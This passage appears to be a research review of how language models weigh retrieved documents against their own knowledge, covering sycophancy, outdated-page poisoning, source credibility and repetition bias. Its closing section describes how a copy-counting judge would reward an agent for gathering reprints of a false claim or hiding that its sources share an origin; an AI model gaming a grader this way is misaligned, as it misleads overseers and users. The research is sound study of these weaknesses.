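The threshold removes small differences that may be noise. Dividing by √*T* limits the advantage of long answers. Without this division, the model learned to repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

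Tan and colleagues recognise that this reward can produce "faithfully wrong" answers, which accurately repeat a document's errors. They therefore add a version in which a program rescales the reward to between 0 and 1 within each group of attempts, then sets it to 0 unless the answer contains the reference answer.

The solvent question shows how each version handles a false page. Suppose the training data mark page A as the supporting document, the reference answer is 5, the threshold is 1, and each answer has four tokens. The log-likelihoods are invented.

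| Answer | With page A | Without page A | *E* | Document reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, from page A | −1 | −7 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5, from memory | −8 | −2 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

The document reward alone trains the model to write 10. Multiplying it by accuracy gives both answers zero, the first because it is wrong and the second because page A made it less likely. Training on these two attempts therefore won't teach the model to repeat the error or to reject the page.

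Qwen3-30B-A3B had an average score over seven datasets of 83.1% after training with an accuracy reward, 85.0% with the document reward and 84.9% with the combined one. On PRGB, which tests faithfulness using placeholders to keep the model from relying on its own knowledge, the scores were 85.9%, 89.5% and 88.9%. Documents also raised the trained model's accuracy more, from 27.9% to 83.8%, a gain of 55.9 points compared with 42.9 for a publicly released version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. These results support training models to use documents, at least when the documents are good.

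Tan and colleagues report no test in which the documents are false and the model should give the true answer. They list this as a limitation and say that the reward may penalise a correct answer that contradicts an erroneous document. They leave how to balance memory against untrustworthy documents to future work.

### Why deference is hard to remove selectively

Research on sycophancy suggests that it is hard to train a model to follow its sources and separately train it to resist false claims. In factual sycophancy, a model endorses a false claim because the user seems to believe it, even though the model would otherwise reject it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this is one case of a general process in which a model revises its answers in response to information in its prompt. Following a retrieved page is another case.

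One experiment tested four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, with a statement added in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the statement more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. Claims returned by a lookup tool were especially persuasive, and agents receive web pages in much the same way.

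Shapira and colleagues then added an equal number of questions that each model had got wrong, with a statement in favour of the correct option. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, the rate rose only to 27% for Opus 5 but to 98% for Sonnet 5. On this mix of questions, a model that adopted every suggestion and one that adopted none would each get half the answers right, so a model could do better only by telling good suggestions from bad ones.

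Attempts to reduce sycophancy also reduced the influence of reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues tried instructions that warned only about the user's opinions, and on open models they also tried adjusting internal activity. The drop in the user's influence and the drop in reliable sources' influence had a correlation of 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for two open ones.

To look for a cause, they searched the two open models for weights that supported sycophantic answers but mattered little for neutral questions and ordinary instructions. They used 512 examples in which the model gave in to a user, none of which mentioned another source. They then set 1,000 weights, out of billions, to zero. The table shows the effect, and its last two rows give the shift in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the option that the source endorses.

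| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed under pressure from the user | 57.4% → 37.5% | 51.3% → 29.4% |
| Shift towards a reliable source's correct claim | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Shift towards a reliable source's false claim | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |

The change weakened useful corrections by 53% in Llama and 25% in Qwen, and harmful corrections by 40% in Llama and 36% in Qwen. Llama therefore lost more of the behaviour that the researchers wanted to keep. Zeroing random weights of similar size had almost no effect on sycophancy, and the models' general abilities changed little.

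When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights but not all, so methods might still separate them. Even if they shared no weights, separating them would be difficult because a false claim and a true correction can reach the model in the same form, as a credible source that contradicts its answer, and the model cannot look up which it is. The experiments used one-sentence claims and the weight analysis used small models, so the trade-off may differ for a large agent that can read whole pages and search for more.

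Training data could include both examples where the model should follow its context and examples where it should not. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained only against misleading cues can learn to distrust all context, and adds matched examples with correct and with irrelevant context so that training penalises this. In CANOE, by contrast, half of the samples reward the model for following a false passage, and none rewards it for rejecting one.

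### Faithfulness that depends on the situation

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a different goal for questions about the world, situated faithfulness, which they define as the ability to answer correctly whether the supplied passage is right or wrong. They test each question twice, once with a correct passage and once with an incorrect one, and average the two accuracies. Giving the true answer despite a false passage therefore counts as a success, whereas in FaithEval's counterfactual task it counts as an error.

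A model can reach 100% accuracy with correct passages, but with incorrect ones it can do no better than its memory allows. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions, regardless of whether the passage is right. The table compares three strategies.

| Share of passages that are right | Always follow the passage | Always use memory | Use whichever is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
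| 80% | 80% | 60% | 92% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 98% |

Huang and colleagues' score corresponds to the top row, where always following the passage is the worst strategy. In the bottom row, that strategy is nearly as good as perfect judgment.

Huang and colleagues used several sets of questions, including one with real mistakes from Reddit posts, and found that models relied too heavily on the passage. They tried two remedies. In one, the model answers separately from memory and from the passage, then reasons about which answer deserves more confidence. In the other, a fixed rule compares confidence scores. Reasoning worked better for GPT-4o, with a gain of 24.2 points over simply supplying the passage, while the fixed rule worked better for the smaller Llama-3-8B.

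They also trained Llama-3-8B to reason better about its confidence. When its own answer was wrong, they showed it a correct passage and asked it to explain why the passage was right, then used that explanation as the preferred reasoning. To get the reasoning to avoid, they falsely told it the passage was wrong. When its own answer was right, they did the reverse with an incorrect passage. This improved performance by an average of 8.9%. Unlike CANOE, this training rewards the model for rejecting a false passage, but only when it already knows the answer.

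Pham and Tran replied in October 2026 that no fixed rule of this kind can be best everywhere, because the right decision also depends on how often the passages are right. If a rule ignores that share, its overall score is an average of its scores on right and wrong passages, weighted by how common each is, so a rule that suits one collection of sources can fail on another. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the passage is right rather than the model's memory equal the odds before looking at the particular question, multiplied by the strength of the evidence.

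Suppose a page gives 10, the model gives 5 from memory every time it is asked, and one of the two is right. Suppose also that the model is six times as likely to be this consistent when its memory is right as when the page is right. If pages are right in three out of four conflicts with the model's memory, the model's consistency lowers the odds in favour of the page from 3:1 to 1:2, so the model should answer 5. If pages are right in nine out of ten, the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:2, so the model should answer 10, even though the page, the question and its memory are the same.

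Pham and Tran's GRACE benchmark keeps the question fixed and changes only the supplied facts. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5, methods that followed the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. One existing method, AdaCAD, gives the text more weight the more it changes the model's predictions, but a large change only indicates that the text and the model disagree, not which is right. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer from memory, AdaCAD led the model to a wrong answer for 70% of the false texts, compared with 20% when the model read the text without it.

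Their own system has the model write down what it knows before it answers, estimates how reliable each of these notes is, and lets the user set the expected share of correct passages. When that share was set to its true value, the system beat the best alternative at every mixture of correct and incorrect passages, by up to 26 points. Outside a benchmark, someone would have to estimate the share, and it could differ from topic to topic. The gains disappeared on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

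## What do models do when a page is false or out of date?

Early question-answering models often ignored the page they were given. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model answered correctly with a supporting passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered Germany. A version of the language model T5 trained on real search queries rarely gave the replacement more than half the time. A version trained on news questions went back to the original answer in up to 75% of cases. Larger models relied on memory more. As model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the share of memorised answers (out of memorised and replacement answers together) rose from under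 15% to at least 50% on questions similar to the training data.

Longpre and colleagues treated answering from memory as a fault. They added altered passages to the training data and counted the answer in the altered passage as correct, much as CANOE did four years later. On the training questions, the share of memorised answers fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered passages rose by 7.1 points for questions whose answers had not appeared in training.

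Recent models follow a page without any such training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Part of the change since 2021 may come from differences between the tests. A model has a reason to doubt a passage with one swapped name, because the other details still fit the true answer, but a fluent false statement contains no such clue.

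The models resisted more when they had already answered the question and the false sentence came afterwards as a new source. Even then, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Models also resisted more when the subject was famous. In this setting, Llama 4 Maverick gave up 84.6% of its answers about obscure subjects and 53.8% of those about famous ones. When the prompt told models to use their own knowledge, they gave false answers 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. These figures probably overstate the harm. Some questions were so obscure that a model may only have swapped one wrong answer for another, and a statement followed directly by a question looks like a reading exercise, in which repeating the statement is reasonable.

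### Dropping a correct answer

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured the harmful case directly in *ClashEval*. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, and altered the answer in each supporting document, with changes ranging from slight to absurd. The table covers cases where the model's answer from memory was right and the document was wrong. In the remaining cases, the model gave a third answer.

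| Model | Took the document's wrong answer | Kept its right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% |

Wu and colleagues summarise their results as models overriding correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, but that is true only of the two OpenAI models. Claude Opus did so half as often, and it accepted documents that corrected a mistake as often as GPT-4o did (90% of the time). A model could therefore resist false documents more often without accepting fewer correct ones.

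Models were more likely to follow a wrong document when its error was small or when they were less confident in their own answer. GPT-4o's answer from memory for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 milligrams. It switched to 45 when the document gave 45, but kept 20 when the document gave 300. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. For every rise of 10 percentage points in that probability, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues used this relationship to build a rule that chooses between the model's answers with and without the document by comparing its confidence in each, relative to its usual confidence in that condition. The rule raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but cases in which it kept a wrong answer from memory despite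 a correct document rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

The effect of small errors makes outdated pages hard to reject. A former safety limit of 10 micrograms is close to the current limit of 5, and a regulator once endorsed it, so the number doesn't look wrong. Popular misconceptions are hard to reject for a similar reason. When Chen, Qian and colleagues inserted them into the retrieved text in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), an ordinary retrieval system answered only 15.0% of questions correctly. They also had the model write down the document's answer and its own answer separately, then identify where the two disagreed. On documents with swapped names, this gave 88.0% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for a prompt that warned about conflicts.

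### Telling models to decline

A model that doubts its passages could decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether instructions can make three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) abstain. Each question came with five passages, in several versions. In the supportive version, the passages contained the answer. In the missing version, they were on topic but did not contain it. In the misleading version, a program replaced the answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, and the other four contained no answer, so nothing in the prompt contradicted the false passage. Of 1,000 questions, 532 allowed a clean replacement.

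The table shows how often the models answered under five procedures, averaged over the models and two sets of questions. Ideally, they would answer 100% of the time when given supportive passages and 0% of the time when given a misleading one.

| Procedure | Supportive passages | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the passages | 91.7% | 58.2% |
| Decline if the passages lack the information | 79.3% | 41.6% |
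| Reason first about whether the passages are sufficient | 78.5% | 37.8% |
| Decline if an answer from memory differs | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| Decline if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 54.7% | 14.0% |

The models could follow an instruction to decline. When the answer was missing, the second procedure cut the share of questions they answered to 1% or less. It failed on misleading passages because it checks whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question, and false passages do contain enough.

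Comparing the passages with the models' memory caught more of the false ones, but the fourth procedure also declined about half of the questions that the models could answer correctly from good passages. The fifth declined fewer of them, but it can't catch a mistake that is also in the models' memory.

Across all five procedures, the models answered 2,350 of the 7,980 misleading cases and declined the rest. Of those answers, 59.6% repeated the planted error, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were correct. The last figure is a poor measure of how well models keep to a correct answer when a passage contradicts it, because they answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly without passages and were instructed to use only the passages when they had them. Setiawan also counts a correct answer here as a failure, because the test rewards only declining.

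Setiawan checked 200 of the program's replacements by hand and found that 26 made the passage incoherent, such as one that produced a war between Indonesia and a brewery. The models' results were slightly worse with those left out. The study did not include large models or models trained to decline.

### Pages that used to be right

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied outdated pages. It compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and turned these into 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and an outdated one. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. The models saw the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and the prompt told them to prefer the most recent information. The table gives average scores, as percentages, for prompts with three passages.

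| Model | One current, two irrelevant | One current, one outdated, one irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.7 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.1 | 34.6 |

One outdated passage lowered scores far more than an irrelevant one, even when the correct passage was also in the prompt and both were dated. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, seems to have relied more on position than on dates. With only the current and outdated passages in the prompt, it scored 61.5 when the current passage came last and 7.8 when it came first. Llama-3.1-70B did better when the current passage came first, scoring 83.9 compared with 61.0 when it came last.

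The models did worse when the search found only outdated passages than when it found nothing useful, because in the second case they tended to admit that they didn't know. Search engines can't easily filter out outdated pages. In Ouyang and colleagues' search engine, outdated pages reached the top five results about as often as current ones (88.4% and 87.1%). Penalizing older pages cut these figures to 49.5% for outdated pages and 70.2% for current ones. All of the outdated passages were earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so they were more alike than the old pages an agent would find on the open web.

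New pages can also mislead when the question is about the past. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, asked models questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014, and supplied copies of the relevant Wikipedia article from different years. On questions the models had answered correctly without documents, accuracy fell to between 76% and 92%, depending on the model, the copy and how it was supplied. The most recent copy lowered accuracy more than the one closest to the year in question. Documents still helped overall. Llama-3.1-70B answered 62% of the questions correctly from memory. With extracts from the closest copy, it got 92% of those and 78% of the others right, or about 87% in total.

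### Stale-document poisoning

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, asked how often an outdated page makes a model answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right. They collected 317 reversals, cases in which official guidance changed, from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. A typical legal reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for forty years had required courts to defer to federal agencies. Each item has a question, the current answer, the former answer and, for each answer, a one-line supporting document that gives a year and a recommendation.

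An item counts as poisoned if the model answers correctly without a document but no longer does so after reading the outdated one. With a neutral heading and no instruction about how to use the document, this happened on 30% of the medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly and on 37% of those that Qwen2.5-7B had. Adding the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation" raised the rates to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. These rates are based on only 53 questions for Llama and 51 for Qwen.

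The next table gives the rates for all four subjects when the prompt contained that instruction.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer, and in medicine they were more easily misled than the smaller ones. GPT-5.5, a newer and much stronger model, did no better there, abandoning 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. It lost a smaller share in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), although those samples are small. Without the instruction, the two small models still lost between 15% and 44% of their correct answers outside medicine.

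Up-to-date documents had the opposite effect. When six models read the current version of the medical guidance, with the same instruction to follow it, they corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes, and no correct answer became wrong. The models followed good and bad documents in much the same way, as one would expect if they were responding to the presence of a document and hardly at all to whether it still applied. Developers need models to accept corrections from documents, because all 12 models in a separate test did worse on recent medical reversals than on old ones, and the gap was statistically significant for 10 of them. GPT-4o, for example, answered every question about old reversals correctly but only 76% of those about recent ones.

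Models may be harder to correct when they aren't instructed to follow the page. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, found that the best predictor of whether a model resists a text that contradicts its memory was how often the fact changes, ahead of how famous its subject is. If so, an up-to-date page has the least influence on a model's answers about the facts that go out of date fastest.

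### Why a date helps so little

In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models can tell when a document no longer applies. They used 50 reversals for which an official source gives the date of the change. Each model answered each question twice, with the same old document and the same two options. The first prompt set the current date before the change, when the old answer was right, and the second set it after the change, when the new answer was right. The score is the percentage of old answers with the earlier date minus the percentage with the later date. A model that always or never follows the document scores 0, and one that always answers correctly scores 100.

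| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Even the large models rarely changed their answer when the prompt gave only the document's date and the current date. When it also gave the date the old guidance stopped applying, they switched almost every time.

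A document's date and the current date don't determine whether its advice still holds. Advice from 2015 may have lapsed in 2016 or may still hold in 2026. To decide, a model has to know whether and when somebody replaced the advice, and it may have learned the new advice without learning when it took effect. If the prompt gives the date the advice ended, the model only has to check whether the current date comes before or after it.

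Experiments inside the two large models support this account. Ahmed and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in the current date. They recorded a model's internal activity at that date in one prompt and inserted it into the other, which shifted the model's preference almost completely to the other answer. Doing the same at the document's date, which was identical in both prompts, had almost no effect. Some of the components responsible were also active when the model compared ordinary dates or checked whether a number exceeded a threshold. The models seem to have used a general ability to compare quantities, which they can apply when a document has an end date. The analysis covered at most 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model's preference changed with the date.

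Recognising that a document might be outdated did not always stop models from using it. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the document, it gave wrong or unclear answers to 35 of the 53 questions on which it had labelled the document superseded. Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. When the model recognised the outdated passage as outdated but failed to recognise the current one as current, 36% of its answers were wrong, compared with 4% when it recognised both correctly.

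Ahmed and colleagues also tried to keep old documents away from the model with a program that ranks search results partly by date. This cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate, but made little difference when there were no dates. When the dates were wrong, the program never chose the current document. Many web pages carry no reliable date, or show the date of the last change to their layout, so an agent on the open web would often have to work with missing or wrong dates.

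### What a claim checker would need

A document has a date of writing, while a fact has a validity period, the time during which it is true. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *NUGGETINDEX*, point out that an article from 2023 may describe the situation in 2020, and that one from 2018 may state a fact that stays true until 2022. They write the period as [*t*ₛ, *t*ₑ), which includes the start and excludes the end. A checker that took this into account would pass a claim about time *t* only if two conditions held:

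the page supports the claim, and *t*ₛ ≤ *t* < *t*ₑ

Suppose the solvent limit was 10 micrograms per litre from 2015 until March 2026, when the regulator lowered it to 5. "In 2019 the limit was 10" meets both conditions. "The limit is 10", written in December 2026, fails the second, though page A supports the number in both sentences. The checker would need to know what time a claim refers to, so whoever splits the report into claims has to keep the dates and record when the agent wrote the report.

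The checker would also need the end date, *t*ₑ, which page A can't supply because nobody writing in 2019 could have known that the regulator would change the limit in 2026. Some pages, such as a tax table for a single year, do give an end date, but most don't. A checker that sees only the cited page therefore can't detect this error. It also can't safely reject every claim from an old page. If 90 of 100 such claims still hold, rejecting them all stops 10 false claims but blocks 90 true ones.

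Zerhoudi and colleagues built a search index that stores the period in which each fact holds. A language model splits documents into single facts, and a program assigns each fact a start and an end. The program looks for phrases such as "since 2019", and otherwise uses the document's date as the start and leaves the end open. If an article has an edit history, the program sets the end to the time when an editor removed the statement. If a newer value for the same subject has at least two independent sources, and only one value can hold at a time, the older value's period ends where the newer one begins. The index marks each fact as active, deprecated or contested and normally passes only the active ones to the model. Compared with other retrieval methods, the index raised the share of answers that were right for the time of the question by 9 points and reduced conflicting evidence by 55%.

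The solvent pages show how such a record can go wrong. Page A, an outdated article, and page B, its copy, give the limit as 10, while page C, the regulator's own notice, gives 5. The index's published algorithm needs more than one source to retire the old limit, so it would mark both values as contested until another page reported the change. According to the written description of the method, however, the index deprecates the new value when the existing one has more evidence. It could therefore deprecate the regulator's limit unless it detected that page B copied page A.

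The method also assumes that edits reflect changes in the world. If an editor corrects a misprinted limit from 10 to 5, the index may record that the limit was 10 until the day of the correction. A checker would then accept "in 2019 the limit was 10", although it was never true. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and exclude coordinated misinformation from the scope of their system.

A validity period doesn't help when a page was false from the start, and in one test a general warning didn't help either. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on a record containing a made-up code for an item, which the model could report or decline to report. The model repeated a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the record carried no warning and in 15 of 24 when a field marked it as "unchecked". In a separate run, the model had a tool that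 looked up the correct code. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and never repeated a false code. The task was artificial, the samples were small, and the tool was always right. An agent on the web would have to check one page against others that may also be wrong.

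## Which source do models believe when sources disagree?

How an agent should handle two pages that disagree depends on the reason. If one page predates a change to a legal solvent limit, the agent should report the new limit. If toxicologists disagree about how strict the limit should be, it should report both views. Cattan and colleagues sorted 458 searches by type of disagreement and specified how a response should handle each type.

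| Type | Example query | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without expressing doubt |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Summarise the different views neutrally |
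| Outdated information | How many exoplanets have astronomers discovered? | Give the latest figure, and mention older ones if useful |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source |

One study tested models from 2024 and 2025, using another model to judge whether each response followed the expected behaviour. With an ordinary prompt, 59.4% to 68.3% of responses did. When the prompt also gave the true type of conflict between the sources, the share rose by 24 percentage points on average. Models identified the type correctly on their own only 53.1% to 65.3% of the time. They did worst on contested questions, where they typically gave only one view, or gave several and strongly favoured one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using step-by-step reasoning, handled 36.2% of these questions as expected, but 87.9% when the prompt gave the type.

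A grounding reward would hardly reflect this improvement. Giving Gemini the type of conflict raised its rate of expected behaviour from 68.3% to 89.3% over all queries, but the share of its factual sentences that the search results supported rose only from 96.2% to 96.8%. One response gave both April 4 and May 30 as the premiere date of the *Prison Break* season, in two sentences that each matched the page they cited.

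Identifying the type of conflict doesn't require a large model. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 11 decision models, which give a probability for each of several fixed answers instead of writing text. On 406 of the same queries, the decision models were right 50.0% to 67.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eight of the 11 did about as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost, when they passed it the quarter of queries they gave the least confident answers to. No system was good at recognising misinformation, although the test contained only four examples. Publication dates made no measurable difference to the decision models' answers.

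### What kind of text convinces a model

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They collected web paragraphs on both sides and gave models pairs of opposing paragraphs, in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer matched its side. The 2023 models they tested could not see who had published a paragraph or when.

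How closely a paragraph matched the question predicted its win rate for every model except GPT-4. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered it. The models' own ratings of how convincing the paragraphs were had little to do with which ones won.

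A more recent experiment found that a source had much more influence on models when it appeared to have done careful research. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company kept. When one source disagreed with the other three and gave no method, the models mostly ignored it. When that source described a plausible method, the models' estimates moved most of the way towards its figure.

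Pradhan and Goley then made the source's statistics impossible. In one version, the source reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400, but a sample that size should give an interval about 3.5 points wide. Valid statistics had given the source more influence than its method alone, and impossible ones produced about 74% of that increase. Yet Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time it reviewed this claim by itself, so models can catch an error when they review one claim and miss it when they combine several sources. In one conversation, Sonnet 4.5 called such an interval suspicious and still gave the source significant weight. A checklist naming the exact statistical checks made Sonnet 4.5 trust the impossible figures less, but also made it trust valid ones less.

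### How models rank publishers

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether the name of a source changes which claim a model accepts. It tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, all released in 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

To keep the models from relying on memory, the study used invented people, organisations and places. Changing one detail at a time, such as a person's nationality, produced 7,440 conflicts between equally plausible claims. Each claim appeared in a small table. The sources, also invented, were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

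The model had to choose between answers A and B, and Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to each. They compared these probabilities with and without source names:

preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 when neither table names a source, and 0.75 when A comes from a government registry and B from a social media user. The preference for the registry is the difference, 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any bias toward answer A itself. Averaging these differences over all conflicts, with the tables in both orders, gives the preference for one type of source over another.

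Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 models they tested preferred a claim with a source to one without. Overall, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven of them ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. When given the option to say that the question could not be answered, most models seldom chose it, although nothing in the prompt could settle the conflict.

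A model's answer about which source is more credible doesn't reliably predict its choices. In 139 of 195 comparisons, models that were asked directly favoured the same source as in their choices, and more strongly, but in 38 they clearly favoured the other source.

### Repeating a claim can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then compared a government source with social media users in three ways. In each, the less trusted side had either two tables of support or two names.

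| Support for the social media claim | Average shift towards it | Which claim the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

Repeating the table had a far larger effect than adding a second person who agreed. Telling models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers? (2026)* found that paraphrased copies of the same evidence also swayed answers, though larger models were more stable.

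The way a search tool divides up a page can affect how much weight a model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four. Splitting the words into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. An agent that receives page A as four search snippets could therefore give it more weight than page C, which arrives whole. Liu and colleagues propose grouping records by source before the model reads them, which requires knowing which records come from the same source.

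Schuster and colleagues changed the model instead. They kept a frozen copy of Gemma-3-4B as a teacher and trained a second copy to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. The training loss has two parts:

loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first part preserves the model's original preferences, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when it sees a copy. The researchers trained on 1,500 conflicts attributed to newspapers and individuals, then tested on other conflicts with government and social media sources, adding a prompt about credibility during the test.

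| Government source against | Effect of repetition (points) | Preference for government (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A claim with no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| A social media user | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

Their main result, a reduction in repetition bias of up to 79.2% with 72.5% of the original preference kept, comes from the top row. They trained only one small model, using short tables and forced choices. The loss also treats every repeated table as adding no evidence. It can't teach a model to recognise an independently gathered second report, since the training data contain none.

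### When a judge mistakes copies for confirmation

Copied articles are common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, linked 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles to a near-copy from another outlet. Most copies in a sample they checked came from news agencies, outlets with the same owner, or syndication.

They then asked four models to judge whether claims were true, including 80 false claims about invented people. The models saw either one report or several from different invented outlets. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted. In the last column, the models saw a note that all the reports were reprints of one story and counted as one source.

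| Judge | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Without a report, the judges accepted at most 1% of these claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so their verdicts depended on the reports rather than the truth. The two small judges ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it so strictly that it accepted fewer claims with three copies and a note than with one report and no note. It also rejected every true claim that carried the note. When Metales and colleagues allowed "Unsure" as an answer, phi4 chose it for 68% of the claims with one report but only 4% of those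 with three copies.

These verdicts matter in training if a judge reads several pages to decide whether to reward a claim. Suppose phi4 gives 1 for a claim it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. A false claim like these would receive 0.21 on average with one report and 0.90 with three copies. An agent that searched until it found two more reprints would receive 0.69 more on average for the same false claim, so training would reinforce the search for reprints.

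Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all the false claims that appeared in three differently worded reports, but only 36% when a note explained that the reports were rewrites of one story. An agent graded by this model would get a lower reward if it revealed that its sources shared an origin. A checker that compares a claim with only one cited page doesn't count copies, but it gives a false claim full marks if that page supports it.

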